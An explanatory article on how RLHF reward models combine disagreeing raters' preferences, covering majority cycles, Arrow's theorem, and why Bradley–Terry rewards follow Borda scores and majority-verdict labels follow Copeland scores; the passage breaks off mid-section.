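# Combining raters' preferences over several behaviour dimensions when majorities cycle: voting rules in reward modelling

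## Raters, rewards and majority cycles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score, to these comparisons and then train the language model further to produce high-scoring responses. The procedure is easiest to justify when raters want the same thing and disagree only because of haste or error. In practice, responses differ on several qualities at once, such as how cautious and how detailed they are, and raters want different amounts of each. Majority preferences can then form a cycle, in which most raters prefer response x to y, most prefer y to z, and most prefer z to x.

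The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and researchers still work on them in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. An election must produce a winner even when there is no clear majority winner, so electoral law supplies a rule. RLHF also always produces a trained model, so some rule has settled any cycle in the raters' preferences, even if nobody chose that rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly treats RLHF as a form of implicit voting. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that when raters really disagree, fitting a reward is more than statistical estimation, because it also determines how much each rater's values count relative to the others'.

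### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already write fluent text and follow instructions. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, which assigns each prompt $q$ a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid q)$ over responses. Developers sample two responses to a prompt and ask a rater which is better. If raters rank a longer list instead, developers usually split the ranking into pairs. The result is a dataset $D$ of triples $(q, a, b)$, where the rater preferred $a$ to $b$.

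To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,a) - r(q,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$, in practice a neural network, so that the observed choices become as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

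$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(q,a,b)\in D} \log \sigma\big(r(q,a) - r(q,b)\big).$$

The formula has one function $r$ and no term for the individual rater, so if one rater picks $a$ and another picks $b$, both choices count as noisy readings of the same underlying quality.

The last step is to optimise the policy against the fitted reward. Left to itself, this optimisation would drift far from the original model, so the objective includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

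$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot\mid q)}\big[r(q,a)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid q)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)\,e^{\beta r(q,a)}$. With $\beta = 10$, a reward gap of only 0.2 multiplies the odds between two responses by about seven. Halpern and colleagues conclude that a way of settling disagreements among raters can have a large effect on the trained model's responses, even if it seems harmless when one looks only at the reward.

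RLHF also differs from an election in that the possible responses to a prompt are practically unlimited, raters see a tiny fraction of them, and the reward model must extrapolate to the rest. The following example avoids these complications by using one prompt and three responses, with every rater's preferences fully known, so any remaining problem comes from the raters' disagreement.

### Three groups of raters in two dimensions

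A behaviour dimension is a quality on which responses differ and about which raters have views. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as examples, and notes that the three are often entangled, since a very helpful response may carry some risk of harm. The ideal-point model, which goes back to the psychologist Clyde Coombs, is a simple way to describe raters who care about several dimensions. Each response and each rater's favourite point have a position in the space of dimensions, and the rater prefers whichever response is closer to that point.

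*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports that researchers have proposed replacing the Bradley–Terry model in reward modelling with the ideal-point model, and blending prototype ideal points to represent each user. *PAL* (2024), a framework for training on differing preferences, rewrites ordinary reward modelling as an ideal-point model in which the ideal point depends only on the prompt. Under this formulation, standard RLHF amounts to assuming that all raters share a single ideal point for any given prompt.

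Suppose they do not. A user asks whether it is safe to combine two common painkillers. Let the first dimension be caution (how many warnings the response contains) and the second be detail (how much it explains). There are three groups of raters. Group A, 40% of the total, wants a plain short answer and has its ideal point at (0, 0). Group B, 35%, wants a short answer with plenty of warnings, at (4, 0). Group C, 25%, wants a full explanation without warnings, at (0, 3). The model has produced three responses:

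- x = (0, 1), a direct answer with a little explanation;
- y = (2, 0), a brief answer with a fair number of warnings;
- z = (0.8, 2.4), a long explanation with a light note of caution.

The Pythagorean theorem gives the distance from each ideal point to each response. For example, the distance from B to z is $\sqrt{3.2^2 + 2.4^2} = 4$.

| Group | Share | Ideal point | Distance to x | Distance to y | Distance to z | Ranking |
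|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.53 | x, y, z |
| B | 35% | (4, 0) | 4.12 | 2.00 | 4.00 | y, z, x |
| C | 25% | (0, 3) | 2.00 | 3.61 | 1.00 | z, x, y |

Every rater here has a consistent ranking, but majority votes between pairs of responses do not produce one for the group. Groups A and C prefer x to y, so x beats y by 65 to 35. Groups A and B prefer y to z, so y beats z by 75 to 25. Groups B and C prefer z to x, so z beats x by 60 to 40.

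A preference matrix shows, for every pair of responses, the share of raters who prefer the response in the row to the one in the column.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | – | 65% | 40% |
| **y** | 35% | – | 75% |
| **z** | 60% | 25% | – |

Most methods for combining raters' preferences use no information about the raters beyond this matrix. Majority margins, the share preferring one response minus the share preferring the other, are often easier to work with. Here they are 30 points for x over y, 50 for y over z and 20 for z over x. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) compare AI agents using such a matrix of margins, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. They don't use scores because scores force a transitive order on the agents (if j is above k and k above l,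 then j is above l), and a mixed population may have no such order even if each person's preferences are transitive.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response, meaning that a majority prefers it in each pairwise comparison. The example has none, because x loses to z, y loses to x, and z loses to y. This is a majority cycle, a loop in which each response beats the next. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty set of responses that each beat every response outside the set, and here it contains all three. If the model had also produced a fourth response w, a rude refusal that everyone ranked last, the Smith set would still be x, y and z. Majority comparisons would then rule out w but not determine which of the other three to choose.

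A majority winner can exist even when some responses form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give a matrix of four responses in which three form a cycle, with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, and the fourth beats each of them with majorities of 51% to 53%. The fourth response is therefore the Condorcet winner and the only member of the Smith set. The cycle below it affects the full ranking but has little effect on what the model should say. Cycles at the top, as in the painkiller example, are harder to deal with.

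That example depends very little on the exact sizes of the groups. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) analyses the same three rankings with arbitrary shares and finds a cycle whenever each group makes up less than half of the raters. Each pairwise majority consists of two groups against one, so only a group with at least half the votes can prevent the cycle.

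The example is also fragile because group B is nearly indifferent between z and x, at distances of 4.00 and 4.12. The 60–40 majority for z counts all of group B's raters as choosing z. If fewer than about 71% of them did so, because the difference is hard to notice, a majority would prefer x to z, and x would beat both rivals. The three-way cycle therefore needs either raters who reliably act on small differences or an example with larger ones. It also needs the second dimension. Duncan Black showed that cycles of this kind cannot arise when ideal points lie along a single dimension, whereas in two or more dimensions there is generally no majority winner. How often real raters produce cycles over real model responses has to be measured.

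### Why no reward reproduces the cycle

Each group's reward for an option can be defined as the negative of the option's distance from the group's ideal point. Group A's rewards for x, y and z would be −1.00, −2.00 and −2.53. The difficulty appears only in the pooled data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states more generally that a family of models may be able to explain every individual's preferences and still contain no model that explains the population's choices.

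No reward can respect all three majorities in the example. Such a reward would need r(x) > r(y), r(y) > r(z) and r(z) > r(x), but the first two inequalities imply r(x) > r(z), which contradicts the third. This argument does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula, the size of the network or the amount of data, so improving any of these cannot help.

Liu and colleagues say that a reward captures a preference if, for every pair of responses, it gives the higher score to the one a majority prefers. They prove that, when there are no exact ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no majority cycle. The argument above shows that a cycle rules out such a reward. Conversely, if there are no ties or cycles, the majority relation ranks the responses from best to worst, and one can assign scores by rank. They also show that checking triples is enough, because any longer cycle includes three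 responses that form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle; if a beats c, then a, c and d form one.

The Bradley–Terry model asks for more than the right order, since it is supposed to match the shares themselves. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show what goes wrong there. If the model held exactly, the reward gap between two responses would equal the log-odds of the share, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Around any loop the gaps must add up to zero, because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

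$$\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) + \big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \big(r(z)-r(x)\big) = 0.$$

The log-odds in the example are 0.62 for 65%, 1.10 for 75% and 0.41 for 60%, which add up to 2.12. Dong and colleagues use sums of this kind to derive a lower bound on the training loss, which rises with the square of the sum. This part of the error remains however well the reward model can tell responses apart.

This test is stricter than the test for majority cycles. If 60% instead preferred x to z, the order x, y, z would satisfy every majority. The log-odds would still not fit, because gaps of 0.62 and 1.10 imply that about 85% should prefer x to z. A Bradley–Terry reward can rank those three responses correctly while getting the shares wrong. With a true cycle, it must also get at least one of the majorities wrong.

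A cruder reward model can hide the cycle. If the network cannot distinguish x from z, it gives both the same reward and the cycle disappears, but it then predicts an even split where the true one is 60 to 40. Dong and colleagues call this a tradeoff between representation and rationalizability, because finer features lose less information about the responses but reveal more inconsistent comparisons. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. This is a reason to choose features carefully, but it does not settle who should prevail when raters disagree, since treating two responses as the same is itself an arbitrary way of deciding between them.

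When majorities cycle, the option that a fitted reward ranks first depends partly on which pairs the raters see. Pásztor and colleagues consider a dataset that lacks one of the three comparisons. If x against z is missing, the remaining data show that x beats y and y beats z. A Bradley–Terry reward fits these two shares perfectly, ranks x first, and predicts that 85% of raters would choose x over z, when in fact 40% would. If x against y is missing instead, y ranks first, and if y against z is missing, z does. The raters are the same in each case, and the developers could not detect the cycle from the quality of the fit, because two comparisons are too few to form one.

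### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, first published in 1950, limits what any method of combining rankings can achieve, including methods that might do better than the majority relation. It applies to procedures that take the rankings of a finite group of people over three or more alternatives and return a group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. If such a procedure ranks a above b whenever everyone does, and if its ranking of a and b depends only on how people rank those two, then it is a dictatorship, meaning that one person's strict preferences always prevail.

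Voting methods usually give up the second of these requirements, independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the general lesson of the literature that followed Arrow. It illustrates the choice among methods with 23 voters, of whom 4 rank the alternatives ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The majority preferences form a cycle, in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, yields 25 points for C, 24 for B and 20 for A. B therefore finishes above A although a majority prefers A. If all 23 voters moved C to the bottom of their lists and changed nothing else, A would have 35 points and B 34, so A would finish above B even though no voter had changed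 their ranking of the two.

The same applies to a reward model, because its scores always rank the responses. If the fitting procedure works for any combination of raters' preferences, preserves unanimous preferences and doesn't always follow the same rater, its ranking of x and y must sometimes depend on how raters rank a third response, z. This matters in practice because developers choose which responses to include in the comparison.

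Arrow's theorem shows that some possible group of raters would disagree in a troublesome way, not that any given group will. Liu and colleagues distinguish their own result from Arrow's on similar grounds. They ask whether a reward can represent the majority preferences that actually exist, while Arrow asked which conditions a procedure can satisfy together. The theorem also doesn't imply that all methods are equally good, since they give up different things and violate independence in different circumstances.

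Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences because he saw no meaningful way to weigh one person's strong preference against another's weak one. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to utilities that can be compared between people, and using grades instead of rankings is another way to avoid the theorem's result. Ordinary RLHF data fall somewhere between rankings and measures of preference strength. The 75% in the preference matrix is the share of raters who prefer y to z, not a measure of how strongly they prefer it. But if raters choose less consistently when two responses are nearly equally good, as group B may well do with x and z, the shares also reflect strength of preference to some degree.

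### What a procedure can do with a cycle

If the model always gives the same response in the painkiller example, a majority would prefer a different one. If it gives x, 60% would prefer z. If it gives y, 65% would prefer x, and if it gives z, 75% would prefer y. A training procedure can handle this cycle in three ways.

A voting rule can break the cycle by producing a ranking that overrides at least one majority. Which alternative comes first depends on the rule, even among rules with a respectable rationale. For the 23 voters above, the Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which in a three-way cycle drops the narrowest majority, puts B first.

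A language model samples its answers, so a voting rule can assign probabilities to x, y and z instead of selecting one of them. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this may be fairer on controversial questions, where any one answer leaves out something that matters to one side. The drawback is that two users who ask the same question may get different answers.

Alternatively, a procedure can change what it aggregates. The cycle arises from votes on whole responses, which don't record where raters' ideal points lie, how much caution and detail each rater wants, or how far a response falls short. A procedure could look for a central position among the ideal points, decide caution and detail separately, or measure how much each response benefits each rater. Group B's near-indifference between x and z, which counts as 35% of the vote in the preference matrix, would then have very little weight.

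## Fitting one reward: the Borda compromise

The simplest way to handle a majority cycle is to use ordinary RLHF unchanged. A Bradley–Terry reward cannot reproduce the cycle in the painkiller example, but fitting one still gives x, y and z a score each, and those scores determine which groups of raters prevail. Under idealised conditions, the scores rank x, y and z in the same order as a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Anyone who considers Borda's rule a fair compromise therefore has a reason to accept the fitted reward.

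### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda score

A response's Borda score is its average share of support against the other responses. The points version used earlier for the 23 voters produces the same ranking, because each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

Suppose that a prompt has $n$ responses, that raters compare every pair equally often, and that the data give the exact share $p(a,b)$ of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. Suppose also that the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others. The theorem states that the fitted reward then ranks the responses by their Borda scores.

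Start with a single pair. Its contribution to the loss is

$$-\,p(a,b)\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)-\big(1-p(a,b)\big)\log\sigma\big(r(b)-r(a)\big),$$

and the derivative of this with respect to $r(a)$ is $\sigma(r(a)-r(b)) - p(a,b)$, the predicted share minus the true one. Raising $r(a)$ therefore lowers the loss whenever the model underestimates the support for $a$ against $b$.

At the minimum of the total loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. Adding up the pairs that include $a$ gives

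$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b).$$

The right-hand side is $n-1$ times the Borda score of $a$. The fit matches each response's average support, though it may get every individual share wrong.

We now add ½ to both sides. Since $\sigma(0)=½$, this supplies the $b=a$ term on the left-hand side, which becomes $f(r(a))$, where $f(t)=\sum_b \sigma(t-r(b))$ is the same function for every response. Each term of $f$ increases with $t$, so $f$ does too. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score, which proves the theorem.

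The argument holds only if the loss has a minimum at finite rewards. If everyone prefers $a$ to everything else, raising $r(a)$ always reduces the loss, so no minimum exists. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, solve this by adding a small penalty on squared rewards. The penalty adds a positive multiple of $t$ to $f$, so $f$ still increases and the ranking is still the Borda ranking.

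The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the second step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. These early versions assumed that the comparisons came from a Bradley–Terry model. In 2009 Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the connection between Zermelo's method and Borda's rule in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied it to RLHF, treating a rater's identity as "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. An instruction to judge harmlessness rather than helpfulness is also hidden context if developers pool the resulting data without recording which instruction each rater received.

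### The Borda winner in the painkiller example

Response x has 65% support against y and 40% against z, so its shares sum to 1.05. The table gives the same calculation for y and z, along with the fitted rewards. Only differences between rewards affect the loss, so they are shifted to sum to zero. The last two columns show the trained policy at two strengths of optimisation, starting from a base model that gives each response a probability of one third.

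| Response | Sum of shares | Borda score | Fitted reward | Probability at β = 10 | Probability at β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.05 | 0.525 | 0.07 | 33% | 3% |
| y | 1.10 | 0.550 | 0.13 | 65% | 97% |
| z | 0.85 | 0.425 | −0.20 | 2% | under 1% |

Response y gets the highest reward, although 65% of raters prefer x to y. The reward also places x above z, although 60% prefer z to x. It therefore contradicts two of the three majorities, while the order x, y, z would contradict only one. The fitted model predicts that 52% of raters prefer y to x (the true figure is 35%), 58% prefer y to z (75%) and 57% prefer x to z (40%).

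Response y is ahead because few raters rank it last. Only group C, with 25% of raters, does so, whereas 35% rank x last and 40% rank z last. Response x has more first places than y, but y makes up for this with more second places.

This result depends on raters comparing each pair equally often. If developers draw both responses in each comparison from some distribution, the Borda score becomes an average over that distribution. Suppose 70% of the draws are x, 15% are y and 15% are z, and a comparison of a response with itself counts as a tie. The scores are then 0.51 for x, 0.43 for y and 0.53 for z, so z leads even though the raters' preferences are the same. The Stanford chapter warns that annotation pipelines may oversample some kinds of response, such as longer or more controversial ones, and so change the implicit voting rule.

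### From small gaps to probabilities

The rewards of y and x differ by only 0.07, so a weakly optimised policy would treat the two almost alike. At β = 10, however, y is about twice as likely as x, and at β = 50 the model almost always gives y. A base model that favours x delays this shift but does not prevent it. If the base model gives x a probability of 60% and y and z 20% each, with the same rewards, x still leads y by 60% to 39% at β = 10, but y reaches 91% at β = 50.

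*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers the limiting case of two responses with almost equal support and no KL penalty. The trained policy always gives the response with slightly more support, and switches completely if the other response moves ahead. With a 51–49 split, the reward gap is 0.04. Starting from equal probabilities, the leading response gets 51% at β = 1, 60% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 100. Calling the Borda reward a compromise can therefore be misleading, because the groups share the output to some extent only at low β. At high β the model almost always gives the same response, and the only compromise is in which response that is.

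Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, has the same ideal solution. Halpern and colleagues show that a response with a higher Borda score gets a larger multiplier on its base probability. The multiplier's size depends on β and the reward gaps, so the Stanford chapter's description of DPO as increasing probabilities in proportion to Borda scores is too strong. In the table, z has 77% of y's Borda score but less than 4% of y's probability at β = 10.

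### The case for accepting the compromise

A majority cycle records which response wins each comparison, but not by how much. The Borda score includes the margins. In the example, y loses to x by 30 points but beats z by 50, and it seems reasonable that the larger majority should count for more. Using the margins also makes the result less sensitive to noise. If the share preferring one response to another moves from 51% to 49%, the majority reverses, but the two responses' sums of shares each change by only 0.02.

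The rule also tends to select responses that many people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the response to which no subgroup strongly objects, rather than one backed by a narrower majority. The rule does not guarantee this, since group C ranks y last. But every response in the example is some group's last choice, and y is the last choice of the smallest group.

Borda's rule also always yields a ranking, even when majorities cycle, and the ranking respects unanimity. If every rater prefers a to b, then each of them gives a more points than b. Restricted reward functions can lose the unanimity guarantee. Developers get these benefits from the standard training pipeline, without knowing which rater belongs to which group.

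Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably regular distribution for every response. Disagreement then acts like measurement noise. The distributions differ when some responses divide raters much more than others, and the condition then fails.

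### A majority winner that loses

The standard objection does not need a cycle. Suppose that three raters rank the responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Response a beats both b and c by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, and a majority even ranks it first. Response b beats c by five votes to none. The sums of shares are

- a: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- b: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
- c: 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4

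so b has the highest Borda score. The fitted reward of b exceeds that of a by about 0.31, which implies that 58% of raters prefer b to a, when in fact 40% do. Collecting more comparisons from the same population would not correct this, because the calculation already uses the exact shares.

The result is harder to accept because it depends on whether the developers included c. Every rater thinks c is worse than b, so no sensible procedure would choose it. Yet without c, the model would give a, which beats b by three votes to two.

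Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the Borda count satisfies unanimity but can fail to rank first a Condorcet winner, or even a response that most raters like best. It can also depart from the majority ranking even when that ranking has no cycles. They also show that replacing the shares with majority-vote labels before fitting removes these failures but discards the size of each majority.

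The objection's strength depends on what a majority is entitled to. In the five-rater case, every rater ranks b first or second, while two rank a last. Choosing b may be acceptable to someone who thinks a model should accommodate both groups, but it is an error to someone who thinks that 60% of raters should get their way whenever they agree on a first choice.

### Bland responses and divided raters

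Critics also object that Borda's rule favours bland responses, which Halpern and colleagues report as a classic complaint. A response that everyone finds tolerable can beat a distinctive one that some raters strongly support and others strongly oppose.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this effect in a synthetic experiment with alternatives placed on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equalled its position for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, its utility was twice its position for half the population and zero for the other half. Average utility therefore rises steadily across the scale, but the Borda score drops from about 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, where opinions divide. The reward they fitted followed the Borda score closely and departed from average utility.

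Majority voting can also select a bland response. If three equal groups each have a different favourite response but all rank the same noncommittal response second, two thirds of the raters prefer it to any given favourite, so it is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. A developer who finds this outcome dull would have to change the aim, for example to variety in the output, because switching from Borda scores to majority comparisons would not change the result.

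Pooled rewards can also have the opposite fault and score responses too highly when they deserve strong objections. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with reward models trained on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The test used pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers. The model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the pooled model. The pooled model kept most of the helpfulness-only model's accuracy in judging helpfulness (68.2% against 72.6%).

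Their remedy was to estimate a distribution of scores for each response and judge the response by a very low percentile, so that disagreement counts against it. The better of two versions cut the rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. The tests covered reward models, not chatbots trained on them, and real networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions exactly. But the results suggest that averaging two behaviour dimensions can be a poor substitute for deciding how much weight harm should have. The remedy would also make blandness worse, since it penalises every response that divides raters, whatever the reason.

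### Maskin's defence

According to the most developed defence of Borda's rule, c is relevant in the five-rater case. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strong because it prevents a procedure from using evidence about how strongly people feel.

In one of his examples, with the letters changed, 45% of voters rank the options a, c, b and 55% rank them b, a, c. If first, second and third places earn three, two and one points, then with 100 voters a gets 245 points, b gets 210 and c gets 145, so a wins. If the first group moves c to the bottom, b wins by 255 to 245, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b. Arrow's condition forbids this reversal. Maskin defends it because placing c between a and b suggests a strong preference for a over b.

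The inference is statistical. Suppose an observer knows nothing in advance about the options, so every assignment of utilities to them is equally likely. If a voter's three utilities are 10, 6 and 0, for example, and c lies between a and b, then a and b must be worth 10 and 0, a gap of 10. If c lies below both, the gap is 4, and if c lies above both, it is 6. For any three utility levels, the gap is largest when c is in the middle, so the expected gap between two options is larger when another lies between them.

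Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, modified independence. The group's ranking of two options may depend on how each person ranks them and on how many other options each person places between them, but on nothing else. This still prevents the familiar kind of spoiler, a candidate who takes first-place votes from a similar rival and so hands victory to someone else. Maskin then proves that Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies modified independence together with some widely accepted conditions. The rule must:

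- rank the options whatever people's preferences are;
- treat all people alike and all options alike;
- respond positively when an option gains support;
- avoid sudden jumps when the shares barely change;
- keep an option on top when separate groups that each produce the same strict ranking, with that option first, vote together.

Maskin illustrates the proof with the same three rankings as in the painkiller example. If the three groups were equal in size, the rule would have to tie x and y. If it put x above y, then renaming x as y, y as z and z as x would leave the same three rankings in the same proportions, so the rule would also have to put y above z and z above x, creating a cycle. Groups A and C both place x directly above y, while B places y two positions above x, so under modified independence only the combined share of A and C can affect how the rule ranks x against y. The two tie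 when that share is two thirds, x ranks higher when it is larger, and y ranks higher when it is smaller.

In the example, 65% prefer x to y, just under the threshold, so y ranks above x. The 75% who prefer y to z are above the threshold, so y ranks above z. The 60% who prefer z to x are below it, so x ranks above z. The result is y, x, z, the Borda ranking. Maskin adds that, for these three rankings, modified independence is equivalent to Arrow's original condition. A procedure that ranks x above y here must therefore violate Arrow's condition or one of the other requirements. The same threshold explains the five-rater case, where 60% prefer a to b.

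Maskin's theorem assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the characterisation to finite groups by adding a condition that limits the effect of small changes in preferences. The other conditions matter too, as the title of Gendler (2024), *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, suggests. Maskin credits Gendler with a non-Borda rule for three options that satisfies every condition except the one on combining groups.

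The defence is weakest in how it weighs one person's preferences against another's. Under Borda's rule, one person who ranks y two positions above x cancels out two people who rank x one position above y. Maskin acknowledges that no single condition states this and that it follows from all of them together. In the painkiller example, B ranks y two positions above x, and the difference in distance is 2.12. A and C rank x one position above y, with differences of 1.00 and 1.61. Maskin's inference is right that B's preference is stronger, but it is not twice as strong as C's. If distance measures dissatisfaction, weighting each difference by the size of the group gives x a narrow advantage, 0.80 to 0.74.

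Positions also don't measure how strongly raters hold their preferences when there are only two options. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information slightly inconveniences the majority but matters a great deal to the minority. If one response mentions the grants and the other doesn't, the Borda score follows the majority. Adding more responses helps only if their positions happen to reflect how much the information matters to each user, and near-duplicates can widen a gap in positions without anyone's preference becoming stronger.

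Raters must also report their rankings honestly. In the painkiller example, group A prefers x to y. If a quarter of its members, 10% of all raters, falsely claimed to prefer z to y, the sums would become 1.05 for x, 1.00 for y and 0.95 for z, and x would win. If the whole group did so, z, their least preferred option, would win, so the tactic requires some knowledge of how others will answer. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that raters can sometimes benefit from a false ranking under any rule that selects a single winner, allows at least three possible winners and is not a dictatorship.

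## Counting majority wins: Copeland rewards

In the five-rater case, ordinary RLHF selects b, although three of the five raters rank a first. People who consider this a mistake usually think a reward should respect the majority in each pairwise comparison. That view is hard to dispute when there are only two responses, because Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only method that treats voters alike, treats the options alike and responds positively to every gain in support. With a third response, Borda's rule can depart from majority rule, because a lopsided win in one comparison can make up for a loss in another. Response b leads because it beats c 5–0, although no rater ranks c first. Maskin treats c's position in the rankings as evidence of how strongly raters feel, but the same raters would have appeared to feel differently if the third response had been different.

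The Copeland score removes this effect of lopsided wins. A response's score is the number of other responses it beats by majority, with a tie counted as half. Arthur Copeland proposed the rule in seminar notes at the University of Michigan in 1951. In the five-rater case, a has two wins, b has one and c has none, so a comes first.

### Fitting a reward to majority verdicts

Xiao and colleagues show that a small change to the training data turns ordinary reward modelling into Copeland's rule. For each pair of responses, developers tally the raters' votes and keep one label, the majority's verdict. They then fit the usual loss to these verdicts:

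$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} m(a,b)\,\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),$$

where $m(a,b)$ is 1 if a majority prefers $a$ to $b$ and 0 otherwise. Xiao and colleagues call this Copeland RLHF. Their theorem says that the fitted rewards rank responses by number of majority wins. As with the Borda theorem, it assumes that raters have compared every pair and that the reward model can score each response freely. It also assumes that no pair is tied and that the loss has a minimum at finite rewards.

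As in the Borda proof, setting the derivative with respect to each reward to zero gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = C(a),$$

where $C(a)$ is the Copeland score of $a$. Next, subtract this equation for $b$ from the one for $a$:

$$C(a)-C(b) = \sum_{c \neq a,b}\Big[\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)-\sigma\big(r(b)-r(c)\big)\Big] + \Big[\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)-\sigma\big(r(b)-r(a)\big)\Big].$$

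Because $\sigma$ is increasing, every bracket on the right is positive when $r(a)$ is larger than $r(b)$, so $a$ has more wins. If the rewards are equal, every bracket is zero and so is the difference in wins. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it beats more responses.

The argument holds for any labels, not just 0 and 1, as long as the two labels in every pair add up to the same total. The ranking then follows the sum of each response's labels. This gives Borda's rule when each label is the share of raters who prefer that response, and Copeland's rule when the labels are majority verdicts.

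Several guarantees that ordinary RLHF lacks follow from counting wins. Suppose there are $n$ responses.

- A Condorcet winner has $n-1$ wins and every other response has at most $n-2$, so the Condorcet winner comes first.
- A response that more than half the raters like best is a Condorcet winner, so it comes first too.
- If there are no cycles, the top response in the majority order has $n-1$ wins, the next has $n-2$, and so on, so the rewards reproduce the whole order.

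Copeland rewards satisfy unanimity, as Borda's rule does. If every rater prefers $a$ to $b$, then anyone who prefers $b$ to a third response also prefers $a$ to it, so $a$ beats everything that $b$ beats. Xiao and colleagues therefore conclude that $b$ never ranks above $a$. But $a$ also beats $b$, so it has at least one more win and ranks strictly higher. For similar reasons, every response in the Smith set ranks above every response outside it.

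The drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one, so raters who are almost indifferent can decide the outcome. In the painkiller example, if 30% of group B chose x over z, x would go from one win to two and z from one to none.

Ignoring margins makes the result harder for a few dishonest raters to change. Under Borda's rule, a tenth of all raters could make x win by falsely claiming to prefer z to y. Under Copeland's rule, the same lie has no effect, because y still beats z by 65 to 35. A larger group can still manipulate the outcome. If all of group A claimed to prefer y to x, y would beat both rivals, and the group might prefer y winning to the risk of getting z.

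### Rewards without a finite value

The proof assumed that the loss has a minimum at finite rewards, but with majority verdicts it often doesn't. In the five-rater case, a wins all its comparisons in the data, so raising its reward always lowers the loss. Lowering the reward of c also always lowers the loss, because c loses all its comparisons.

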